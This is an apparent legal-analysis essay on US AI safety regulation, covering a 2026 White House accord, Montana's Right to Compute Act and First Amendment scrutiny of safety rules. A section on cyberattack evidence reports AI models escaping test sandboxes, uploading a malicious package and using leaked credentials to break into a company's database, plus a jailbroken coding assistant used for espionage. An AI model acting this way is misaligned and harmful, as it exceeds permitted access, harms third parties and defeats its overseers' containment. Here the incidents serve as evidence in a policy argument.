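President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and report to an independent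 committee of its board.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. Each company promised to set up an internal safety team and engage an outside auditor before the end of the year, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

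The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a company that hires an auditor by choice has no First Amendment claim. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a private decision normally counts as the government's only if officials used "coercive power" or encouraged the decision so strongly that it was really their own. Trump called the White House's safety accord with major AI developers "morally binding," and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

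A company trying to prove coercion could point to the events of June. On June 2, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The order created no licensing requirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's license demand led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Forlini (2026) reports that the government then worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's public release in July, and that Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model. The task force also has power of its own, since Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead it.

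There is also good evidence that the companies acted willingly. Trump said that AI firms should police themselves, and Microsoft and Amazon, which also build models, did not sign. Two weeks before the signing, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test models before deployment (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). A threat to cancel a contract or block a release unless a company hired an auditor would suggest coercion. Even then, hiring an auditor is not speech, so the company would have a much stronger First Amendment claim if officials also demanded a say in what its models told the public.

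The commitment could become legally binding without any threat. According to Mascellino, the accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. If that happened, a court would review an audit statute much as it would review the Illinois one. If a company falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, the FTC could also sue it for deceiving customers, but that would not compel an audit.

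If a large developer writes its accord commitments into its California safety framework, the state can also penalize it for breaking them while they remain there. Illinois will let a developer comply with its act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved. A developer that chooses this option violates the Illinois act if it falls short of the federal standard. The accord doesn't appear to qualify, because the Illinois provision also requires federal standards for reporting safety incidents, and the accord's four layers contain none.

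## State right-to-compute laws

A developer that uses the First Amendment to challenge a compute cap or testing mandate must first connect computing to speech, which is often difficult. A state legislature can remove that step by protecting computing itself. Montana did so on April 16, 2025, when Governor Greg Gianforte signed SB 212, the *Right to Compute Act*.

The sponsor of SB 212, Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, had already passed a 2023 law that protected Bitcoin miners from "undue discrimination," according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). SB 212 is much broader and applies strict scrutiny when the state or a local government restricts the private ownership or lawful use of almost any computing tool.

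### The right and its definitions

In the Act's opening findings, the legislature said that the Montana constitution's guarantees of freedom of expression and the right to acquire, possess and protect property "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools. In the preamble, legislators also acknowledged that industry leaders think some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety.

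Section 3 establishes the right by requiring that any government action restricting private ownership or lawful use of computational resources be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." This standard is strict scrutiny, and the word "demonstrably" suggests that the government has to bring evidence.

Section 3 is badly drafted, however. After mentioning these restrictions, it adds the words "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression." A court could read these words as a description of all restrictions on computing, so that every restriction counts as an infringement and faces strict scrutiny. It could also read them as a condition that requires a challenger to first prove an infringement of property or speech rights, in which case the Act would add little to the constitution. The findings support the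 first reading because they state the same standard without the extra words.

"Computational resources" are any digital or analog tools, systems or infrastructure that help people compute or that store, transmit or use data. The term covers phones, data centers and trained models. Read literally, it also covers slide rules. "Government actions" include statutes, ordinances, permits, tests and administrative practices if they restrict the "common or intended use" of the resource by its owner or the owner's invitees.

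The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means can't achieve. It gives four examples:

- making sure that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI develops a risk management policy;
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content;
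- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances from data centers.

Other interests can qualify too. An earlier version of the bill in the Montana Legislature limited the qualifying interests to public health or safety, which would have made many rules against fraud harder to defend.

### AI that controls critical infrastructure

Section 4 contains the only duty the Act places on private companies. If a "critical" AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, whoever uses the system must develop a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

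Legislators took the list of facilities from a Montana law on trespassing at industrial sites, *82-1-601. Definitions* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025). The list's 22 categories include refineries, power plants, dams, railroad yards and prisons, but not data centers.

The duty is light. The company must write its policy "after deploying the system," but it has no deadline and doesn't have to show the policy to anyone. The Act sets no penalty for failing to write one, and a plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies the duty. An AI system is critical only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision," a term the Act doesn't define. Chatbots fall outside the definition if their terms of use prohibit unlawful content. The Act also refers to an international standard as "ISO/IEC 4200," which appears to be a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001.

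Zolnikov's original bill would have required a company to be able to switch off the AI system's control of a facility and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed that requirement. In a State Policy Network article promoting right-to-compute laws, Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute themselves list human override mechanisms among the safeguards a right to compute can accommodate.

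### What the Act cannot do

The Act is strongest against city councils and state agencies, which have to obey state statutes. It is much weaker against a later Montana legislature, because one legislature can't bind the next. This is true even though the Act's text covers future statutes ("government actions" include laws, and "government entity" includes the state). In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that Congress can always repeal an earlier statute or exempt a new one from it, and can do so by implication. A Montana court would probably take the same view. It would try to reconcile the Act with the later statute, and if it couldn't, the later and more specific statute would normally prevail.

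The right would be stronger if the Montana Supreme Court agreed with the legislature's findings, since no statute can override the state constitution. But judges decide what the constitution means, and they don't have to accept the findings. In *Wadsworth v. State* (1996), the court recognized a right to pursue employment that the constitution doesn't list. It later added that this right doesn't include a right to a particular job free of state regulation. By the same reasoning, a constitutional right to own and use computers might not include a right to train very large models without oversight.

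**Lawful purposes.** The Act protects computing only for lawful purposes, so it doesn't cover someone who uses a computer to steal bank details. Barkley and Chinault say that a driver who breaks a traffic law while following Google Maps is still liable. The limit is harder to apply when the state forbids the computing itself. If Montana banned training runs above a certain size, it could argue that such a run no longer had a lawful purpose, but that reading would exempt every such ban from the Act. A court would more likely ask whether the developer's purpose, such as building a translation system, would be lawful without the challenged rule.

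**Who can sue.** The Act doesn't expressly let anyone sue, and it doesn't provide for damages or attorney's fees. The federal Religious Freedom Restoration Act, by contrast, expressly lets people raise a violation as a claim or a defense. A Montanan could probably still use the Right to Compute Act as a defense against a fine, or ask a court to declare an ordinance invalid. A city might argue that section 3 protects "citizens" and not an out-of-state corporation, though the definitions refer to any "owner."

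Section 6 of the Act leaves federal law alone, as the U.S. Constitution would require anyway. The Act therefore did not protect Anthropic's customers in Montana when the Commerce Department restricted the company's models in June 2026. It also could not block a bill that Representative Debbie Dingell of Michigan introduced in Congress in December. According to *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills* (Edwards, 2026), the bill would create a federal permit system for data centers and make permits depend partly on developers covering the costs their projects create.

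Montana also cannot override other states' laws. A developer in Bozeman that offers a frontier model to Californians must comply with SB 53, and one that operates in New York will have to comply with the RAISE Act. Because the leading developers sell their models nationwide, those laws can affect the models that Montana users receive.

### A county limit on data centers

Local rules on data centers are likely to test the Act sooner than rules on AI models. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted almost 400 new data center bills in statehouses and Congress over 12 months. About 11 percent of the bills in the 2026 sessions created or increased incentives for building data centers, compared with 32 percent in an earlier count.

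Suppose a Montana county bars data centers from being louder than 50 decibels at the nearest home at night and from drawing more than 50 megawatts of power. A company that wants to double the size of its 40-megawatt center challenges both rules.

The Act appears to cover both rules because the county is a government entity, the data center is a computational resource, and each rule restricts how the owner may use it. Without the Act, a court would probably apply rational-basis review, as it would to most other zoning rules.

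The noise rule would probably survive a challenge. A common-law nuisance is an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land or with a right shared by the public, and loud noise every night is a standard example. The Act recognizes preventing nuisances from data centers as a compelling interest, so the county can act before the noise disturbs residents. It would still need evidence that 50 decibels is a sensible limit. The county's case is stronger because the company can choose how to quiet its fans.

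The county would have much more trouble defending the power cap, because a well-insulated 80-megawatt center could disturb its neighbors less than a badly built 20-megawatt one. If the county is concerned about residents' electricity bills, it would have to prove a separate compelling interest, since higher bills probably aren't a common-law nuisance. The company could then point to a less restrictive rule, such as making data centers pay for the power lines and plants they need.

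The county might do better to rely on the right to a "clean and healthful environment," which is in the same section of Montana's constitution as the right to property. The Montana Supreme Court enforced that right in *Held v. State* (2024) by striking down a law that kept agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions in environmental reviews. The county would still have to show why protecting the environment required a cap at 50 megawatts.

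A ban on all new data centers would be even harder to justify, because it would also stop quiet and efficient ones. The county's best defense might be to argue that a company that has only an empty field doesn't yet own a computational resource. The company would reply that the Act protects the ability to own one, and that the ban takes that ability away.

Some supporters consider the nuisance exception too generous. The Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the "Right to Compute"* (2026), commenting on a bill with the same wording, warned that a town could approve a data center and then declare it a nuisance after an election. The foundation proposed allowing nuisance objections only before approval. That would protect investors but leave neighbors worse off if a center turned out louder than its owner had promised.

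### A state test for large models

Suppose Montana requires developers to test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations for its ability to help with biological weapons. Developers could not offer the model in Montana until the state had received the results.

If the legislature passed this rule in 2027, the new statute would probably prevail over the Act wherever the two conflicted. A careful drafter would remove any doubt by explicitly exempting the new statute from the Act. But if a state agency adopted the same rule under its existing powers, the Act would apply in full.

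The developer challenging the agency could point out that the Act lists a "test" as a possible government action and machine learning as a computational resource. The agency might answer that a test doesn't restrict anyone's use of a model. That would be a good answer if the developer could sell the model during the test, but this rule delays the model's release in the state, which restricts its intended use.

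Preventing mass deaths is not one of the four listed interests, but a court would almost certainly find it compelling. The agency would find it harder to prove that the rule is necessary. The developer would argue that leading companies already test for this danger, that some large models have no biology capabilities, and that a delay in Montana offers little protection when people in other states can use the model. The agency would have a better case if it accepted tests done elsewhere and delayed only models that failed.

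The testing requirement would probably face only rational-basis review under the First Amendment alone, but in Montana it would face strict scrutiny, at least if an agency imposed it and it delayed a release.

The Act would give developers much less protection from a law requiring them to publish a safety framework. Having to write and post a document doesn't restrict anyone's use of a computer, so a developer would have to rely mainly on the compelled-speech cases. Barkley and Chinault object to California's SB 1047 because it regulated models by their scale without any demonstrated harm. SB 53 also uses scale, but most of its duties concern what a developer publishes and reports.

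### The ALEC model and other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, publishes a model *Right to Compute Act*. The model act has nearly the same strict-scrutiny clause as Montana's law and the same four compelling interests, but it leaves out the one safeguard Montana kept, the duty to write a risk policy for AI in critical infrastructure.

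New Hampshire considered both a constitutional amendment and a statute. The amendment, the New Hampshire General Court's *CACR 6* (2025), would have guaranteed individuals the right to "freely access, use, and employ computation resources." It needed two-thirds of the votes cast on the question in November 2026. It would have bound later legislatures, which could not have repealed it by an ordinary vote.

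That permanence made CACR 6's poor wording a bigger problem. The amendment didn't define computation resources or exclude unlawful purposes. Under its first sentence, the right "shall not be infringed," but its second forbade only restrictions that "unreasonably burden" it, so judges would have had to guess how strictly to review a law. The House Judiciary Committee voted 17–0 to recommend that the House reject it. In the committee's report, which the New Hampshire General Court published in December 2025, Representative Paul Berch warned of extensive litigation, constitutional protection for people who prey on children online, and mistakes that would be very hard to correct. The House rejected the amendment by voice vote in January 2026.

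Representative Keith Ammon, who had sponsored the amendment, also sponsored the proposed statute, HB 1124, and used an AI tool to deliver audio testimony at its public hearing. The bill followed ALEC's model but added privacy to the constitutional rights it relied on. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB 1124* (2026) also avoided the ambiguity in Montana's section 3, because it would have prohibited any unjustified restriction on lawful computing, even if a challenger did not also prove an infringement of speech or property rights.

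HB 1124 still had no provision on how to bring a claim. In *Testimony in Support of HB 1124*, Chinault suggested adding a section on how people and businesses could dispute a violation.

The New Hampshire House passed HB 1124 in March 2026 after a committee endorsed it 15–0. But 96 of the 108 public comments opposed the bill, according to Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026). The New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026) shows that the Senate referred the bill to interim study on May 14. The referral ended its chances for the session.

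Ohio's HB 392 is closer to Montana's law because it combines the right with risk policies for AI-controlled infrastructure. It had four committee hearings, and opponents testified about data centers' water use, not the right itself, according to the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026). The bill was still in a House committee in late April 2026, and it will lapse at the end of the year unless the legislature passes it. Legislators in South Carolina and Virginia also introduced right-to-compute bills.

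Arizona enacted a much narrower law in the same month as Montana, HB 2342, which stops local governments from restricting an individual's use of computing power at home. As of December 2026, Montana's Act appears to be the only broad right-to-compute law in force, and no court appears to have applied it.

### Arguments for and against the right

Supporters fear that governments will start requiring permission for ordinary computing. Zolnikov told Pluribus News that most states were "going in the wrong direction because of fear-mongering." Barkley and Chinault give the example of a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server. They answer critics who think the Constitution already protects such uses by arguing that a legislature should state an implied right clearly when a new technology becomes a target of regulation. The trade group NetChoice supported HB 1124, saying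 it extends free expression and privacy to the digital tools people use every day.

A statute adds protection that the First Amendment cases don't provide, but the home server is a poor example of what frontier AI laws regulate. Chinault argues that limits on computing hurt startups, students and researchers first, because they can least afford to comply. This is a good argument against broad permit systems, but it has little force against the three frontier laws, which reserve their heaviest duties for the largest developers.

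Chinault also wants states to justify restrictions with "demonstrable harm, not speculative risk." That standard works well for familiar dangers such as fraud, where officials can point to victims, but badly for a danger that could kill thousands of people the first time it occurs. Montana's Act does not specify what kind of evidence is enough. A court could reduce the problem by accepting evidence from safety tests and near misses, or it might require proof of past injuries.

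Other critics object to the loss of local control. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis by a group that defends local governments' powers, notes that most of these bills would impose a very high legal standard on any local restriction of AI. The exception for data center nuisances partly addresses this objection. It would help a county limit noise but might not help one worried about electricity prices or the loss of farmland.

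The most basic disagreement is about the analogy between computing and free speech. Barkley and Chinault place computers in the same tradition as the printing press, which Americans have long been free to own and use. The comparison is fair when someone uses a computer to write, publish or read. But a printing press affects the world only through people who read what it prints, whereas a computer can also control equipment directly, for example by shutting down a pump.

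The analogy also supports less protection than Montana provides. A content-neutral rule that burdens speech usually faces only intermediate scrutiny. A newspaper's printing plant has to follow the same building, noise and electrical codes as any other factory, and courts usually review those codes under the rational-basis test. In Montana, a noise limit that restricts a data center faces strict scrutiny, so a company that processes payroll records there can have a stronger claim against the limit than a newspaper would have against a noise limit on its printing plant.

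Courts rarely apply strict scrutiny to limits on property rights, which supporters can cite as another basis for the Act. Courts have let cities restrict what owners build on their land since the Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926, and states can require owners to register their cars and have them inspected. A legislature that shares Barkley and Chinault's concern about home servers could protect home computing, as Arizona did, without giving the owner of a large data center the same protection.

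## Whether safety rules would survive heightened scrutiny

If a court applies heightened scrutiny to a safety rule, the government has to justify the rule with evidence, which is difficult when the rule is meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened. What a judge will accept instead of evidence from a past disaster depends on the level of scrutiny, the kind of harm and, to some extent, which government is defending the rule.

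### When judges demand proof

In 2005 California banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors. The Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out games for their content. He wrote that a state must identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech is necessary to solve it.

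California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent video games and harm to minors. It offered psychologists' studies, most of which found correlations and very small effects. In one study, children who had just played such a game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore." California argued that its legislature could draw its own conclusion from competing studies. Scalia answered that the state bears the risk of uncertainty under strict scrutiny, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice."

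The state's main expert had also testified that television violence had effects about as large as those of violent video games, and that Bugs Bunny cartoons also had such effects. California had not restricted cartoons, so its law was underinclusive, meaning that it did not cover other causes of the harm the state claimed to be fighting. The industry's voluntary ratings already kept many violent games from children, and Scalia did not think the state had a compelling interest in closing the modest gap that remained.

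Calvert, Bunker and Bissell suggest that the majority may have demanded too much of social science. Justice Samuel Alito, who would have struck down the law only for vagueness, warned judges against assuming that a new technology is just like an older one. A state defending an AI law would quote that warning, but only Chief Justice John Roberts joined his opinion.

### When judges accept a prediction

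In the *Turner Broadcasting* litigation, the Court was much more willing to trust a legislature. Congress had required cable operators to carry local broadcast stations because it predicted that many stations would otherwise lose their audiences and fail. In 1994 the Court applied intermediate scrutiny but sent the case back for more evidence. It upheld the law 5–4 in 1997 after asking whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not whether its prediction was correct.

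In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court extended this kind of trust to a law that restricted speech because of what it communicated. The plaintiffs wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group how to settle disputes peacefully under international law. Nobody showed that such a lesson had ever led to an attack, but the Court accepted, 6–3, the government's argument that any help frees a group's resources for violence and makes the group look legitimate. According to Faegre Drinker (2010), the Court stressed its respect for Congress and the executive branch on threats about which "information can be difficult to obtain." The Court also emphasized that the plaintiffs could still say or write whatever they liked about the group on their own, and it did not guarantee that the statute would survive in later cases.

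In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data because China had better ways to get such information. The Supreme Court, applying intermediate scrutiny, found it enough that Congress had reasonably inferred that China might do so. Chinese law let the government demand the data, and American officials had spent years negotiating with the company over the problem. The D.C. Circuit had earlier upheld the same law while assuming that strict scrutiny applied, so a well-supported prediction can sometimes pass even that test.

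As with espionage, nobody can wait for an AI catastrophe to happen in order to measure the harm. But a state can order tests of an AI model and publish the scores, whereas a foreign government hides its plans. A judge may therefore expect a legislature worried about AI to offer evidence of the risk, rather than just ask the court to trust its judgment.

### Whether a state gets the same deference

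California relied on *Turner* in *Brown* and lost. Scalia rejected the comparison because *Turner* had involved intermediate scrutiny, not because California was a state. Under intermediate scrutiny, states and cities do get some room to act on predictions. In *City of Renton*, a zoning case, the Court let a small city rely on Seattle's experience with adult cinemas instead of doing its own study. Salib, who uses the case to defend AI safety laws, concedes that it was far from certain the cinemas caused crime. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check their users' ages, without making Texas prove that no less restrictive rule would work.

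A state has a much weaker claim to the extra deference in *Humanitarian Law Project*, which rested on the federal government's responsibility for foreign affairs and national security. California could instead rely on its long-standing power to protect public health, but that power also has limits. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), a religious freedom case, the Court applied strict scrutiny and blocked New York's pandemic caps on attendance at worship. It acknowledged that judges are not public health experts but still examined whether the caps were stricter than necessary.

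National-security deference could even work against a state. If the Justice Department told a judge that a state AI law was harming the country's defenses, the developer would cite *Humanitarian Law Project* against the state. A state's best protection is a detailed record of the hearings, expert testimony and test results that its legislators considered before they voted.

### Evidence that models can attack real systems

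The best new evidence for a state defending a safety rule concerns cyberattacks. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and they could in fact reach the internet. The testers had also left off the safeguards Anthropic builds into its products.

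In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when researchers re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, it usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

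Other companies and testers have reported similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account of the problem, mentions that several OpenAI models also broke out of an isolated test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 in a test where the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Misconfiguration therefore doesn't explain every case.

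These disclosures support rules that require developers to isolate dangerous tests, monitor agents and report incidents quickly. They also support outside audits, because Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents, and in July the company called the others closer to operational failures, a view it withdrew in September. Its pre-release checks had not revealed a risk of misbehavior this serious. A state could cite that failure to justify requiring better tests, though a developer could cite it as proof that tests are unreliable.

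A developer would also argue that the incidents were far from catastrophic. Nobody died, and no reported loss came close to the $1 billion in the state statutes. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use and found that Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. The developer would cite the lower rate as progress made without regulation, and the state would reply that 30 percent is still alarming.

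Real-world misuse strengthens the state's position. CircleID reports that hackers tricked Anthropic's coding assistant into helping with an espionage campaign against 30 organizations in September 2025. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, but the AI carried out about 80 to 90 percent of the work without direct human control.

### Evidence on biological weapons

The evidence on biology is more ambiguous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five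 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

A developer would present this as a failure to prove harm, much like California's in *Brown*. It would add that both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. It could then argue that the state has chosen not to regulate YouTube despite its similar effects, just as California had chosen not to regulate Bugs Bunny cartoons in *Brown*.

But the trial does not rule out that models help. So few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent) and generally got further through the procedures. The researchers' pooled estimate was that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warned against treating their result as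 a worst case, because they tested novices using models from mid-2025.

Under *Turner*, a legislature could reasonably infer a growing danger from this modest effect, the models' high scores on biology exams and the improvement since 2025. Under *Brown*, a range that includes no effect looks like the ambiguous proof that Scalia rejected. The trial is therefore much stronger support for continued testing than for a ban on answering biology questions.

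The state has its strongest evidence for rules against AI agents breaking into computers, but those rules may never face heightened scrutiny. Rules on how AI models answer biology questions are more likely to face strict scrutiny, and the public evidence supporting them is thinner.

### A narrow duty and a broad ban

Suppose a state is choosing between two rules. The narrow one requires developers to test whether a model can break into well-defended networks on its own or guide a layperson through making a mass-casualty pathogen. If it can do either, they must add safeguards that reliably block that use before offering the model to the public. The broad one bans offering the public any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

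Suppose also that 40 models are above that line, and that testing would find one of the two abilities in six of them and in four smaller models. The broad ban would keep 34 harmless models from the public and miss four of the ten dangerous ones. The narrow duty would require safeguards on all ten, and the developers of harmless models would lose only the time and money spent on tests.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the ban would not fail just because it misses the four smaller models, since a law may address only part of a problem. The burden on the 34 harmless models is a more serious flaw. The narrow duty would probably survive if the safeguards did not also block a great many harmless answers. The state could still use the 10^26 threshold to decide which models need testing, as long as the duties above it were light.

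Under strict scrutiny the broad ban would almost certainly fail, because the narrow duty is itself an obvious less restrictive alternative. The narrow duty would have a real chance. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest, and the state could show an actual problem with cyberattacks, though it would need better evidence on pathogens. (In Montana, an agency whose rule restricted computing might need such evidence even if no speech were involved.)

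The wide safety margin that Salib wants would be a weak point under strict scrutiny. A legislature could reduce that problem by applying the margin to the strength of the safeguards and keeping the list of forbidden help short. For example, it might require a model to withstand 1,000 expert attempts to extract help with a pathogen, rather than extend the ban to answers about rat poison. Developers would probably still block some harmless questions, and the state would have to show that it had kept that loss small.

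### Less restrictive alternatives

Less restrictive alternatives matter most under strict scrutiny. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court left in place an order blocking a federal law against online material harmful to minors, because the government had not shown that filtering software on home computers would be less effective. A developer challenging a safety rule would similarly ask why the state could not rely on one of several milder measures.

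**Punishing the attackers.** In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Court said that the normal way to deter illegal conduct is to punish the person who engages in it. A state can already imprison anyone who builds a biological weapon, and it could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Screening is a strong alternative for pathogens because it restricts no speech. To defend a safety rule, the state would have to show that some attackers could evade screening. It could also argue that prison does not deter people who expect to die in an attack, and that prosecuting an attacker would not undo an epidemic.

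The state could let victims sue a developer whose model contributed to a disaster. Salib argues that lawsuits deter small and moderate harms well but can't adequately deter a pandemic, because no company could pay for one. If a developer worth $500 billion contributed to a disaster that cost $5 trillion, it could lose at most a tenth of that amount. Liability also may not restrict speech any less than a precise rule, since a company that fears a ruinous verdict may block far more answers than the rule would require.

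Under controlled access, a developer could offer a model's advanced biology abilities only to scientists whose identity it has checked. This restricts much less speech than keeping the model off the market, so a court would expect the state to consider it before adopting a ban. It still burdens people who want to read anonymously. The Texas age-check law survived a similar objection, but the Supreme Court tied that decision to the state's power to keep sexual material from children. Controlled access works only while the developer controls the model's weights.

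Leading companies already test their models voluntarily, and a developer would compare this to the video game industry's voluntary ratings in *Brown*. Justice Scalia wrote in that case that a government has no compelling interest in each additional percentage point of progress toward its goals. That reasoning makes sense when the remaining failures are a few teenagers buying violent games, but it is much less convincing if one failure could kill thousands of people. A state could also cite the 2026 incidents as evidence that careful companies do fail.

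A state can't simply assert that these alternatives wouldn't work. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the Court ruled against Massachusetts in *McCullen* because the state had not seriously tried measures that had worked elsewhere. In the TikTok case, by contrast, officials had explored an agreement with the company for years before Congress acted.

### Speech that helps someone commit a crime

A state can avoid these tests if the speech falls into a category that the First Amendment does not protect. The most relevant category is speech integral to criminal conduct. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice* (1949), a union of ice peddlers picketed a Missouri wholesaler to make it stop selling to nonunion peddlers. The wholesaler would have violated the state's antitrust law by agreeing, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the picketing. The exception also covers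 offering to sell illegal drugs or giving a burglar the code to a safe.

The exception usually depends on what the speaker knows or intends, so it covers less of a law like SB 1047 than suggested in Lawfare. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to build a weapon of mass destruction only if the teacher intends the lesson to help with a violent crime or knows that the student plans one. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court upheld a ban on encouraging illegal immigration after reading it to cover only people who purposely ask for or assist particular illegal acts.

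A state could therefore punish a developer that learned a customer was planning a nerve gas attack and kept helping. It could not use the exception to justify a general duty to test a model or block its answers before release, when the developer knows of no particular crime. The incitement rule from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) is no easier to meet. It lets a state punish speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, but a safety law applies long before any attack is imminent.

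The state can't create a new First Amendment exception for dangerous AI outputs merely because their harms outweigh their benefits. The Supreme Court refused to create one for violent video games without evidence of a long tradition of forbidding such speech. The closest thing to such a tradition for AI is the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons research, which date from 1946. Mark and Scher consider those rules a reasonable model for classifying AI research, but they expect courts to treat classification as a classic prior restraint. The government might then have to meet a standard like Justice Stewart's in the Pentagon Papers case, and the 2026 incidents probably don't meet it.

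### Challenges to a whole law

A developer that challenges a whole rule on its face, as Bernstein did, must also meet the standard in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Supreme Court held that a facial challenge based on the First Amendment succeeds only if the rule's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A court must first work out everything the rule covers, then decide which applications are unconstitutional and weigh them against the rest.

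All nine justices agreed to send the Florida and Texas social media cases back because the lower courts had focused on the main feeds of sites such as Facebook and had not considered how the laws applied to direct messages, online marketplaces or payment services.

This helps a state whose safety rule has many applications unrelated to speech. The narrow duty would cover chatbots, but also models that design proteins, run factory equipment or attack computer networks. A developer that proved the duty unconstitutional for a chatbot's biology answers would not have shown that it was unconstitutional in most of its other applications. The court would probably leave the rule in force and let the developer bring a narrower challenge over how it applied to that chatbot.

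*Moody* is less helpful to a state defending a disclosure duty. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit found that the reports California required on risks to children raised the same First Amendment problem for every company covered, so it could judge the requirement as a whole. It sent other parts of the law back for the fuller analysis *Moody* requires. A developer could argue that a duty to publish a safety framework likewise compels speech every time it applies. Licensing rules without definite standards can also still be challenged on their face, as in *Lakewood*.
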